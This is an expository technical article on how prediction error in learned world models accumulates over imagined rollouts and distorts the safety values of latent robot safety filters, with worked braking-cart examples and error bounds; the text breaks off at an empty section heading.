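# How prediction error accumulates in imagined rollouts and distorts learned safety values

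## Safety values learned inside a world model

A safety filter is a program that checks each action a robot is about to take. If the action would make failure unavoidable, the filter substitutes a safer one. Engineers can build such filters from equations for problems like keeping a car from hitting a wall, where a few positions and speeds describe the situation and the laws of motion are simple. For tasks where nobody can write down the equations, roboticists have turned to *world models*. These are neural networks that learn, from recorded camera images and actions, to encode a scene into a compact vector and predict how that vector changes when the robot acts. The robot can then practise inside the model and learn which situations lead to unavoidable failure, without having to fail repeatedly in the real world.

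Each predicted step is slightly wrong, and these errors accumulate over a long imagined rollout. Researchers don't yet know how much of the error ends up in the robot's estimate of what is safe.

### Failure becomes unavoidable before it becomes visible

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm handle an open bag of Skittles on a table. The only safety rule was that no sweets may fall out. If the arm grips the bag by its closed end and yanks it upwards, the sweets will spill, but for a moment the cameras still show an intact bag and a clean table. By then, neither slowing down nor turning the bag the other way up can prevent the spill. A detector that recognises spilled sweets would raise the alarm only after the damage, so the robot needs to recognise the earlier moment when the spill becomes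 unavoidable.

In a simulated task from the same work, a robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones, and it fails if a red block falls over. In one recorded sequence of 28 steps, a red block lay flat only at the last step, but the learned filter marked failure as unavoidable from step 14, when the blocks began to tip, a gap of 14 steps.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a standard method in control theory, finds this earlier moment by working backwards from the failures to every state from which failure is unavoidable. It needs a description of the state and a model of the dynamics. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) reports that exact computation becomes impractical beyond about five continuous variables. The method does not work for the bag, which would take more variables than that to describe. The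 cameras also cannot see where the sweets lie inside, and nobody has a usable model of how gripper, soft bag, sweets and table push on one another.

### Encoded and imagined latents

A world model replaces the missing state with a *latent state*, the compact vector $z$ in which the model represents the situation. It has two working parts:

$$\text{encoder: } z_t \sim \mathcal{E}(z_t \mid \hat z_t, o_t) \qquad\qquad \text{latent dynamics: } \hat z_{t+1} \sim f(\hat z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

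Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ (camera images, plus readings such as the position of the arm) and $a_t$ is the action. The sign $\sim$ means that the model may draw its output from a probability distribution. The latent dynamics predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. This prediction is an *imagined latent*, which the papers call the prior, and it carries a hat because no observation has gone into it. The encoder then combines the prediction with the new observation into an *encoded latent*, which the papers call the posterior. Even a "compact" latent can be large. It had 544 dimensions in a simple driving experiment, and for the bag it consisted of 256 image patches with 384 numbers each.

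The recurrent state-space model, a common design, is trained with a loss that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. As Seo and Bajcsy (2026) describe in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, the loss pulls the predicted distribution over the next latent towards the one that the encoder infers after receiving the next real observation. DINO-WM, the model for the bag, has a frozen image encoder that needs only the observation. Its dynamics learn by *teacher forcing*, which means that the model makes each training prediction from real inputs, never from its own earlier predictions. Both methods reduce the *one-step error*, the gap between the predicted next latent and the one encoded from the next real observation, but neither eliminates it.

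The robot also needs a definition of failure. A *margin function* $\ell(z)$ gives every latent state a score, which is negative when the state is itself a failure. The *failure set* $\mathcal{F} = \{z : \ell(z) < 0\}$ contains all such states. For a car and an obstacle, the margin could be the distance between them. No such formula exists for spilled sweets, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,300 recorded trajectories: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which the robot lifted the bag without a spill and 150 in which sweets ended up on the table. The lead author marked the frame in each trajectory after which everything counted as failure, which took about two and a half hours in total. The training loss penalises the classifier when a safe latent state scores below a small positive number $\delta$, or a failed one scores above $-\delta$.

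*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways to use these labels: training a classifier on top of a frozen world model, adding the labels to the world model's own training loss, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. The choice matters because a filter can only distinguish situations that the encoder represents differently. If a safe scene and a dangerous one receive the same latent, the filter cannot tell them apart, however accurate the later predictions are.

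### The safety value and its backup

The margin function judges only the present moment. The *safety value* $V(z)$ looks ahead: it is the worst margin that will occur from $z$ onward if the robot takes the safest available actions. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, write it as

$$V(z_t) = \sup_{\pi}\, \inf_{s \ge 0}\, \ell\big(\xi^{\pi}_{z_t}(s)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and $\xi^{\pi}_{z_t}(s)$ is the latent state that the policy reaches $s$ steps after $z_t$. A positive value means that some policy keeps the robot out of failure for good. A negative value means that every policy fails sooner or later.

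Nobody can check every policy over an endless future, so the computation relies on a relation between neighbouring states:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the latent that the model predicts after action $a$. If the prediction is random, the formula averages $V(z')$ over the possible outcomes. The inner maximum picks the action that leads to the safest next state. The outer minimum then caps the result at the present margin, because nothing that happens later can undo a failure now. By contrast, in ordinary reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, so a good enough future could outweigh one spill.

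A *backup* is an update that sets a state's value in this way, from its own margin and the value of the predicted next state. In a simplified version of the blocks example, suppose that standing and tipping blocks both have a margin of +1 and fallen blocks have −1. The value of "fallen" is −1. From "tipping", every action leads to "fallen", so its value is min{+1, −1} = −1, although nothing has fallen yet. From "standing", a hard push leads to "tipping", which has a value of −1, while easing off leads to a settled state worth, say, +1. The maximum over actions comes from easing off, so "standing" keeps the value +1.

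Each backup carries the failure's effect on the value estimate one step further back in time. In the recorded sequence, the warning came 14 steps before the visible failure, so this effect had to pass through a chain of backups. A learning program uses its current estimate of $V(z')$ in place of the part of the future it has not rolled out, so it doesn't have to wait for the chain to finish. This shortcut is known as *bootstrapping*.

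### Adding a target

A robot that never touches the bag never spills it. Hsu and colleagues make this point about safety rules in general: standing still usually satisfies them. To demand progress as well, one adds a second score $r(z)$, non-negative when the state lies in a target set (the bag is up in the air, for example) and negative elsewhere. The backup becomes

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max\big\{r(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\big\}\Big\}$$

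The new inner maximum compares being at the target now with the best the robot can achieve by continuing, and the outer minimum still prevents any failure state from having a positive value. The result, called the *reach-avoid value*, is positive when some policy can reach the target without failing on the way. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses these signs, and adds a discount, for a drone that has to overtake another in a race. Hsu and colleagues use the opposite signs, so negative values are good.

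Hsu and colleagues explain why computing "can reach the target" and "can stay safe" separately, then taking the states that pass both tests, gives the wrong set of states. From some states the arm could lift the bag and could also avoid a spill, but no single course of action does both. The two tests also wrongly exclude states from which the robot can reach the target before failing, if failure is unavoidable in the long run.

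Most published latent safety filters leave out the target and learn the avoid-only value. These include the Skittles filter, the filter that Cao and Bansal build on, and *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), which lets the user specify a new failure at runtime by supplying a picture of it. One advantage of an avoid-only value is that it doesn't depend on the task. Nakamura and colleagues, for example, used a single filter to guard a human operator and two different imitation-trained policies.

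### Training in imagination

The latent space has hundreds of dimensions or more, which is too many to tabulate $V$, so a neural network has to approximate it. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model, froze it, and then used it as the robot's entire environment while learning the safety value, so the real arm did not have to move again. The learning procedure repeats four steps.

1. **Encode a real observation.** The program picks a random observation from the recorded dataset and encodes it. Starting from an arbitrary vector would be easier, but such a vector may correspond to nothing the world model has ever seen.
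2. **Roll the model forward.** The current safety policy proposes an action, the latent dynamics predict the next latent, and that prediction becomes the input for the following step. The resulting sequence is an *imagined rollout*. The number of steps before the program restarts from real data is the *rollout horizon* (25 in the driving experiment).
3. **Store the transitions.** Each step goes into a memory called a replay buffer. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, spell out the record: the latent $z$, the action $a$, the margin $\ell(z)$ and the predicted next latent $z'$.
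4. **Update critic and policy.** The *critic* is a network $Q(z,a)$ that estimates the safety value of taking action $a$ in $z$ and behaving as safely as possible afterwards. The program draws stored transitions and moves $Q(z,a)$ towards the target $\min\{\ell(z),\ Q(z',a')\}$, where $a'$ is the action that the safety policy would take in $z'$. It then adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic scores higher.

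The fourth step computes its target with the avoid-only backup, using the critic's own estimate for the rest of the future. In practice, all these filters also apply a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes the repeated updates converge to a single answer. When the robot has only a few possible actions, such as the simulated car's three steering commands, the program can compare their scores directly and needs no separate policy network.

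### At runtime

Once deployed, the filter imagines only one step ahead, much less than during training. At each step, the encoder turns the current observation into a latent $z_t$, the task policy or a human operator proposes an action, and the latent dynamics predict the next latent $\hat z_{t+1}$. If $V(\hat z_{t+1})$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over for that step.

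In theory $\epsilon = 0$ would be enough, since a value of zero separates safe states from lost ones. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy set it at 0.4 for the simulated blocks and 0.3 for the real arm to allow for numerical error and delay. These allowances are wide, given that they squash the margins into the range from −1 to +1. On the real arm the loop ran 15 times a second, so the model had to predict only about 67 milliseconds ahead before a new image arrived. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues skip even this one prediction and feed the encoded latent and a candidate action directly to the critic, largely for speed. The critic can score 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds, whereas running each candidate through the world model exhausted the graphics card's memory at 50 candidates.

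### No observation corrects an imagined state

While the robot operates, each new observation helps correct the latent state, so a bad prediction has little time to do harm within the filter's own loop. A training rollout contains only one real observation, at its start. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, note that imagination can use only prior latents, because there are no observations to encode. Each later prediction starts from the output of the previous one, with no new observation to show whether the sequence has left the path the real robot would have taken. *Drift* is the gap that has opened after many steps between the imagined state and the state that the same actions produce in reality.

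In a 25-step rollout, one stored transition starts from an encoded latent and the other 24 start from imagined ones. This also affects the margin scores, because the classifier was trained on encoded latents but scores imagined ones during the rollout.

In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car has to avoid two regions, but the recorded data never show it entering one of them. When the world model imagines the car driving into that region, the car "teleports" and appears somewhere else, unharmed, in the next imagined image. A backup through this transition produces a *false safe*, a state with a positive learned value, meaning safe, from which the car cannot avoid failure. The cause here is missing data more than slow accumulation of error, but a drifting rollout can corrupt the value in the same way. Cao and Bansal warn that an optimistic world model makes the filter overconfident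 and delays its interventions when they are needed most. Errors can also make the filter too cautious. In one case, a world model trained on data without right turns led the filter to classify states as unsafe even though turning right would have saved the car.

The critic cannot detect these errors from its own training loss because its targets come from the same world model. It can fit them perfectly and still be wrong about the real robot. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy acknowledge that even a perfectly optimised value in their own filter would ensure only that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure *in its representation of the world*. They leave to future work the question of how errors in one learned component propagate to downstream safety assurances.

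## How small prediction errors grow and enter the safety value

We can calculate by hand how much a prediction error changes the safety value when a world model slightly overestimates a cart's braking. The cart rolls towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², but the world model predicts 5.25 m/s². Time advances in steps of 0.05 seconds.

After one step of braking, the predicted position is wrong by ½ × 0.25 × 0.05², or about 0.0003 m, and the predicted speed is wrong by 0.0125 m/s. This model would probably pass a test of one-step accuracy. But the stopping distance from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ is $v^2/(2a)$, which is 10 m in reality and 9.52 m in the model. If the wall is 9.8 m away, the imagined cart stops 28 cm short of it, while the real one hits it at 1.4 m/s.

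Let the margin be the distance left to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. Full braking is the safest action, so the true safety value $V$ and the model's version $\hat V$ at distance $D$ and speed $v$ are

$$V = D - \frac{v^2}{10}, \qquad\qquad \hat V = D - \frac{v^2}{10.5}.$$

At 10 m/s, the predicted and true stopping distances differ by 0.48 m, roughly 1,500 times the position error of a single step. Every state at that speed between 9.52 m and 10 m from the wall is wrongly judged safe. The width of this band grows with the square of the speed, from 12 cm at 5 m/s to 1.9 m at 20 m/s.

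### How fast drift can grow

The growth of drift is limited by the largest one-step error in any state, $e$, and the *Lipschitz constant* of the dynamics, $L$. After one step, two nearby latents are at most $L$ times as far apart as they were before. Over repeated steps, differences shrink toward zero if $L$ is below 1 and can grow exponentially if it is above 1.

Write $\hat f$ for the model's dynamics and $f$ for the real ones, under the same actions. The imagined path $\hat z_0, \hat z_1, \dots$ and the real path $z_0, z_1, \dots$ start from the same latent, so the drift $d_0$ is zero. At each later step one can insert the model's prediction from the *real* latent between the two paths:

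$$d_{k+1} = |\hat f(\hat z_k) - f(z_k)| \;\le\; \underbrace{|\hat f(\hat z_k) - \hat f(z_k)|}_{\text{old drift, stretched}} + \underbrace{|\hat f(z_k) - f(z_k)|}_{\text{new error}} \;\le\; L\,d_k + e.$$

The drift is therefore at most $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two and $e + Le + L^2e$ after three. After $H$ steps, the sum of this series gives

$$d_H \;\le\; e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $eH$ when $L = 1$.

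*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves this bound for models whose predictions are random, generalising a slightly looser result for deterministic ones. Error is measured here by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The proof assumes a fixed sequence of actions, which matches the definition of drift.

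If a policy instead reacts to the latent it receives, the imagined and real robots choose different actions as soon as their latents differ, so $L$ must account for both the dynamics and the policy. A policy whose actions change abruptly with small changes in the latent can make this combined constant much larger. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes the policy's Lipschitz constant in its error bound.

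For $e = 0.01$, the bound gives the following limits on drift:

| $L$ | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.98 | 1,378 |

With $L = 0.9$, the drift never exceeds $e/(1-L) = 0.1$, however long the rollout. With $L = 1.1$, the upper bound on the drift eventually doubles about every seven steps. The same one-step error can therefore lead to negligible drift or to a worthless prediction, so a low training loss alone is weak evidence that a long rollout is accurate.

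The figure of 1,378 is a worst case that no real model would reach. The bound assumes that the model makes its largest error at every step, the dynamics stretch every difference by the largest factor found anywhere, and all the errors push in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, so with $L = 1$ and independent errors of size 0.01, the typical drift is about $e\sqrt{H}$. That is 0.05 after 25 steps and 0.1 after 100, compared with a worst case of 1 after 100 steps. A network's outputs also tend to stay within a limited region, and some rollouts settle into familiar states instead of diverging.

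The bound can be exact when errors are systematic. Asadi and colleagues show this for a linear system whose model adds the same small constant at every step. The braking cart is close to this case. Treating its position in metres and its speed in metres per second as a single two-number state gives an $e$ of 0.0125 and an $L$ of 1.025. $L$ is slightly above 1 because a difference in speed turns into a difference in position. When the imagined cart stops after 38 steps, the bound allows a drift of 0.78, and the actual drift is 0.66.

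A second derivation of the bound uses the real dynamics applied to the imagined latent, $f(\hat z_k)$, as the middle term, so $L$ becomes the constant of the real dynamics. Asadi and colleagues prove both versions and keep the smaller constant. The second version is hard to use for a world model because it requires the one-step error at imagined latents, where there is no observation to measure it against. Some imagined latents may not even correspond to a real situation. The first version requires the error only along the real path, where recorded data exist.

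The growth rate also seems to matter in practice. Asadi and colleagues trained models of two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They limited the size of the network's weights, which also limits its Lipschitz constant. They then trained policies inside the models and tested them on the actual tasks. An intermediate limit gave the best policies. Presumably a very tight limit prevents the model from reproducing the real dynamics, so $e$ rises as $L$ falls.

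### A minimum does not add errors up

A drifting rollout gives wrong margins, and how much damage these do depends on how the value combines them. The safety value takes the worst margin along the path. If every margin on the path is wrong by at most some amount, the worst margin is wrong by at most that same amount:

$$\Big|\min_k \ell(\hat z_k) - \min_k \ell(z_k)\Big| \;\le\; \max_k \big|\ell(\hat z_k) - \ell(z_k)\big|.$$

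This holds because, at the step where the real path has its lowest margin, the imagined margin exceeds the real one by at most the largest error. The imagined minimum can be no higher than the imagined margin at that step, so it exceeds the real minimum by at most the same amount. Swapping the two paths gives the bound in the other direction. This property makes taking the minimum a *non-expansive* operation. If $\ell$ has Lipschitz constant $L_\ell$, the error in the worst margin is at most $L_\ell$ times the largest drift on the path.

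Prediction errors distort a sum of rewards much more than a minimum. For the cart, the largest error in the predicted distance to the wall is 0.48 m, but a score that summed the distances over the 38 braking steps would be wrong by 5.9 m. With $L = 1$, $e = 0.01$ and a margin that changes one for one with the state, 100 steps of worst-case drift can change a minimum by 1 and a sum by 50.5.

This explains why the literature on ordinary reinforcement learning is so concerned with compounding. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls error that grows with the square of the horizon a major issue of model learning. Asadi and colleagues bound the error in a sum of discounted rewards by

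$$\frac{\gamma\,K_R\,e}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)},$$

where $K_R$ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later steps. They state the theorem for $L$ below ½, but the series in their proof converges whenever $\gamma L$ is below 1. At $L = 1$, the denominator becomes $(1-\gamma)^2$, the squared horizon of the survey.

A safety value is less exposed to drift than a sum of rewards because it depends only on the worst margin along a path. It ignores errors at steps where the margin stays comfortably high, so a rollout can go badly wrong in an open area of the room without changing the value. But a minimum doesn't average out errors. Suppose the true margins along a path are 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, and the model predicts all of them correctly except the third, which it puts at +0.1. The worst margin changes from −0.1 to +0.1, and a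 doomed state becomes a false safe. In a sum, the same error would only raise the total from 1.0 to 1.2.

Much the same holds for the reach-avoid value. Along a given path it equals

$$\max_{t}\,\min\Big\{r(z_t),\ \min_{s\le t}\ell(z_s)\Big\},$$

the best moment to be at the target, capped by the worst margin up to then. Maxima are non-expansive too, so the result is wrong by at most the largest single error in $r$ or $\ell$ on the path. Drift after the robot has arrived makes no difference. However, one imagined step that strays into the target set can be enough to turn the value positive, as long as the imagined path has stayed out of failure until then.

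A small drift per step can flip a reach-avoid value if the task takes many steps. Li and colleagues give an example with a number $x$ that grows by 1% per step. A controller can push it by up to 0.01 per step and a disturbance by up to 0.005. The target lies below −1, and the system fails at −2. Against the worst disturbance, the controller can bring $x$ to the target from any start between −2 and 0.5, but at 0.5 it can only hold $x$ in place. The undiscounted reach-avoid value therefore jumps at 0.5.

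Suppose a model of this system is biased towards the target by 0.0001 per step. In the model, the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.51, a shift of 100 times the one-step error. At 0.505, the true value is about −1.5 and the model's value is about +0.5. The values differ because the real and imagined paths end up in different places after nearly 600 steps, even though $L$ is only 1.01. The minimum and maximum don't amplify the error in this example.

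### What repeated backups can add

A latent safety filter learns its value through backups rather than by following each path to its end, so we also need to know how far errors in the model can shift that value.

The backup in these filters includes a discount, which comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

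The purpose of the discount factor $\gamma$ is to make the backup a *contraction* (*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Applying the backup to two different value functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeated backups therefore converge to a single value function, the *fixed point*, from any starting guess.

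Let $T$ be the backup with the real dynamics and $\hat T$ the backup with the model's, and let $V$ and $\hat V$ be their fixed points. Write $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest gap over all states. Then

$$\|\hat V - V\| = \|\hat T\hat V - TV\| \;\le\; \|\hat T\hat V - \hat TV\| + \|\hat TV - TV\|.$$

The first term on the right compares two value functions under the same backup, so it is at most $\gamma\|\hat V - V\|$. The second compares the two backups on the same value function. They differ only in the next state, by at most $e$. If $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L_V$, this changes the value of the next state by at most $L_V e$, and neither the maximum over actions nor the minimum can enlarge the difference. Collecting terms gives

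$$\|\hat V - V\| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, L_V\, e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Seo and Bajcsy derive the same bound for a fixed policy, but replace $L_V e$ with the largest difference in the expected value of the next state.

The bound is uninformative at the settings people use. Nakamura and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.9999$, which makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ equal to 9,999. With $e = 0.01$ and $L_V = 1$, the bound on the value's error is about 100. But their margins lie between −1 and +1, so the value does too, and its error could not exceed 2 even if the model were random. The bound falls below 2 only when $L_V e$ is below 0.0002.

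Seo and Bajcsy's result has the same limitation. They bound how much safety a policy optimised for the model's ordinary predictions can lose under the worst plausible dynamics. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in world-model training, and they cap it at 2 because the values cannot differ by more. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the bound drops below 2 only when the divergence is less than about five billionths.

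The bound is so loose because it assumes that every backup over an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10{,}000$ steps adds a new error in the same direction. Most failures are much less than 10,000 steps away. Once the path reaches its worst margin, the minimum returns that margin, and later states do not affect the value. If the worst margin lies $N$ steps ahead, the argument above needs only about $N$ links and gives an error of roughly $N L_V e$. For a failure 14 steps away, as in the toppling-blocks sequence, the error is about 0.14 at $e = 0.01$ and $L_V = 1$.

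That estimate is more useful, but it depends on $L_V$, which nobody knows for a learned filter. A classifier that separates "standing" from "fallen" may drop from nearly +1 to nearly −1 over a short distance in latent space, and the value built on it can be at least as steep. In the example with the controlled number $x$, the undiscounted value jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Li and colleagues prove that their discounted version is Lipschitz whenever $\gamma L$ is below 1. At $L = 1.1$, this requires a discount factor below 0.91, which limits the effective horizon to about 11 steps.

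In the cart example, each backup adds to the error in the safety value. At 10 m/s, the predicted speed after one step is too low by 0.0125 m/s, which makes the next state look about 2.5 cm safer than it is. The addition is smaller at lower speeds, where a given error in speed changes the stopping distance less. Over the 38 steps, the additions sum to exactly 0.48 m, the total error in the value. The speed error contributes more to this total than the position error of 0.3 mm. A small error in a quantity that affects later safety can distort the value far more than its size suggests, and an average one-step error over all 544 dimensions of a latent does not separate such errors from less important ones.

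### Wandering states and chained bias

Model error can enter the safety value in two ways, and it is easy to confuse them because both involve small errors that accumulate.

Imagined states drift from the states that real observations produce. Late in a rollout, a latent may represent a blurred or impossible scene. The margin classifier's score for such a latent is unreliable, and the critic then trains on that score. This is why Nakamura and colleagues stop their rollouts after 25 steps.

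Drift alone does not make a stored transition unfit for training, though, because the critic's target spans a single step and involves no comparison between step 25 and step 0. An imagined cart that is 45 cm from where the real one would be still has a possible position and speed, so a backup from there is as good as any other. Drift does harm when the latent state corresponds to no real situation, when the model's one-step error is larger there than on the recorded data, or when the rollouts spend their steps on states the robot will never visit. Drift would have more effect on a learning algorithm that computed its targets from whole rollouts, because the drifted margins would then directly enter the first state's target.

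The second way prediction error enters the safety value is through a small bias passed along a chain of backups, which does not require long rollouts. If the program restarts the cart from a recorded position and speed after every step, no imagined position is off by more than a third of a millimetre, but each transition still uses a deceleration of 5.25 m/s². The value at 10 m/s comes from the value at 9.74 m/s, which comes from the value at 9.48 m/s, and so on down to a standstill. Once the backups converge, they give the same $\hat V = D - v^2/10.5$ as before, with the same false safes. This value equals the worst margin on a complete imagined path, although the program never rolled one out. For the same reason, the fixed-point bound does not contain the rollout horizon $H$.

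Observations at runtime don't repair this either, because they correct the latent state and not the value function. Suppose the task policy fully brakes the real cart starting 9.8 m from the wall, when it is already too late to stop in time. Even with the exact position and speed at every step, $\hat V$ stays positive until the cart is 4 m from the wall and moving at 6.5 m/s, at which speed it needs 4.2 m to stop.

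Comparing the critic with its own targets gives no warning of an error that both share. Cao and Bansal report such a failure in a simulated car. They trained its world model on 1,500 trajectories without slippery ground, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. ACoFi, one of the filters they tested, compares the critic's score with its bootstrapped target and becomes more cautious when the score is too high. After the car entered the zone, the measured discrepancy stayed at zero for several steps, the filter did not adapt, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's explanation is that the comparison measures agreement between two estimates based on the same wrong dynamics. They added a large mismatch after training, so the case shows that the comparison can miss model errors, but not how often it would miss ordinary ones.

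Restarting rollouts more often limits how far states can drift, but it does not reduce a chained bias. Reducing a systematic one-step bias helps with both the drift and the chained bias.

### Choosing the best action favours errors that look safe

The errors described so far could make the value either too optimistic or too cautious. A model that underestimated the cart's brakes would produce a value that is too cautious by a similar amount. Taking the maximum over actions, however, favors errors that make the value too optimistic.

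Suppose a robot is in a state where all three possible actions lead to failure, and each has a true value of −0.1. The model's errors independently raise or lower each action's estimated value by 0.2, with equal probability. These errors average zero, but the backup takes the highest of the three estimates, so the state looks unsafe only if all three errors are negative, which has a probability of one in eight. In the other seven cases, at least one action appears to have a value of +0.1, and the state becomes a false safe. With ten such actions, the probability of a false safe rises to 99.9%.

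Scattered prediction errors are more likely to make a lost state look safe than to make a safe state look lost. A state is lost only when every action fails, so an optimistic error on one action is enough to make it look safe. For a safe state to look lost, the model must mispredict the outcome of every action that would have saved the robot. This does happen, as with the world model that had never seen a right turn.

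The effect occurs in the cart example even without randomness. Suppose the cart has two brakes that each deliver 5 m/s², but the model predicts 5.25 for one and 4.75 for the other. The average error is zero, but the safety policy picks the brake that appears stronger, so the value is calculated as if the cart could brake at 5.25 m/s². The policy picks the same brake at each step, so the optimistic error enters every step of the calculation and the pessimistic error never offsets it.

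With continuous actions, the safety policy is a network trained to choose the actions that the critic scores highest. In effect, this training searches for actions whose predicted outcomes are better than their real ones. If the world model contains a transition like the car's "teleport", the search will tend to find it.

Double deep Q-learning, which Nakamura and colleagues use for the simulated car, is a standard reinforcement learning remedy for part of this problem. It selects the best action with one network and scores it with another, so that a random error in one network does not affect both the choice of action and its value. This does little against errors in the world model, because both networks learn from the same predicted transitions. An action whose outcome the model gets wrong will tend to score well in both.

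Taking the minimum over time has the opposite effect. If a path stays at a true margin of 0.1 for two steps, again with independent errors of ±0.2, the lower of the two imagined margins is negative in three cases out of four, so a safe path looks like a failure. Random margin errors along a fixed path therefore make the value too cautious on average, while random errors across actions make it too optimistic. Which effect is larger depends on how the errors vary from step to step and from action to action. The bounds above cannot be used to tell which is larger, because they include only the size of the largest error.

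## The case for short rollouts

If error builds up with every imagined step, the simplest remedy is to imagine fewer steps. The braking cart's predicted position is off by 12.5 cm after 20 steps and 45 cm after 38. A learning program that restarts from a real observation every 20 steps never trains on the worst of those states. It can still learn about distant failures, because bootstrapping carries their effect back through many short rollouts. On this view, the model should predict only the near term, which its training loss covers, and the critic should estimate the value of what comes after.

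### Branched rollouts

The idea of using short rollouts comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) proposed the *branched rollout*, which starts from a state the robot visited under an earlier policy and runs the model forward for $k$ steps under the current policy. Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, is the special case $k = 1$. Many methods of the time instead started every rollout at the beginning of the task, which tied rollout length to task length. Because long rollouts were unreliable, developers often tested these methods on shortened versions of the standard 1,000-step benchmarks.

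Short rollouts have a cost of their own. Their starting states come from the old policy, and a few steps leave little time to reach the states that the new policy would visit. Janner and colleagues bound the combined effect. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the old and new policies, and $\epsilon_m$ the model's one-step error under the new policy. Both use total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the policy's real return falls short of its return in branched rollouts by at most

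$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_m\right].$$

The first term is the error from starting in the old policy's states, and it shrinks as the rollout gets longer. The second is accumulated model error, which grows. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the first term by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by $\epsilon_m$. The first imagined step therefore lowers their sum if the model error $\epsilon_m$ is smaller than the policy difference $\epsilon_\pi$, and further steps keep lowering it until $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ drops below $\epsilon_m$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the best length is 11 steps if $\epsilon_m$ is 90% of $\epsilon_\pi$, and 69 steps if it is 50%.

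However, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on states the new policy will visit, where there may be no data yet. Janner and colleagues also prove a bound that uses only the model's error on the old policy's data. In that bound, each extra step adds at least $2\epsilon_\pi$ and removes at most $\epsilon_\pi$, up to a common factor, so the best rollout length is always zero. To justify using the model at all, they trained models on one policy's data and tested them on later policies. The error rose as the policies moved apart, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

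Their experiments support very short rollouts. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse than those trained on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm did without a model after 3 million. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents short branched rollouts as a way to reduce compounding error.

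All of these experiments measured reward, and their models predicted a simulator's physical state instead of a latent state encoded from images. Janner and colleagues also kept collecting data with the current policy and retraining the model on it. This keeps $\epsilon_\pi$ small, and the retraining can correct the model's errors in states the policy visits. A latent safety filter that learns from a fixed set of recordings has neither advantage. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, practical implementations train on a mixture of imagined and real transitions, with the real ones included to limit model bias. The imagined transitions may outnumber the real ones by 5 to 20 times. The training procedure for latent safety filters described earlier stores no real transitions.

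### Caps in latent safety filters

Nakamura and colleagues cap rollouts for their simulated car at 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds of driving. Seo and colleagues allow at most 20 steps for a similar car and 30 for manipulation tasks. Cao and Bansal describe their 2026 filter without giving a cap. The need to limit drift explains why Nakamura and colleagues set a cap, but not why they chose 25 steps rather than 10 or 100.

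For the car, the geometry suggests that these caps are more than long enough. It drives at 1 m/s and turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m. The obstacle has a radius of 0.5 m. A car heading straight for the obstacle's centre must start turning at least 1.02 m from that centre. If it turns a moment too late, it clips the obstacle after another 0.73 m, or about 15 steps. A rollout of 20 or 25 steps can therefore include both the last chance to turn and the collision. In the toppling-blocks sequence, the corresponding gap was 14 steps. Short rollouts suit these tasks, so success on them is weak evidence about tasks where failure takes longer. The cart needs 38 imagined steps to stop, so a 20-step cap cuts its rollouts roughly in half.

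### What the critic has to supply

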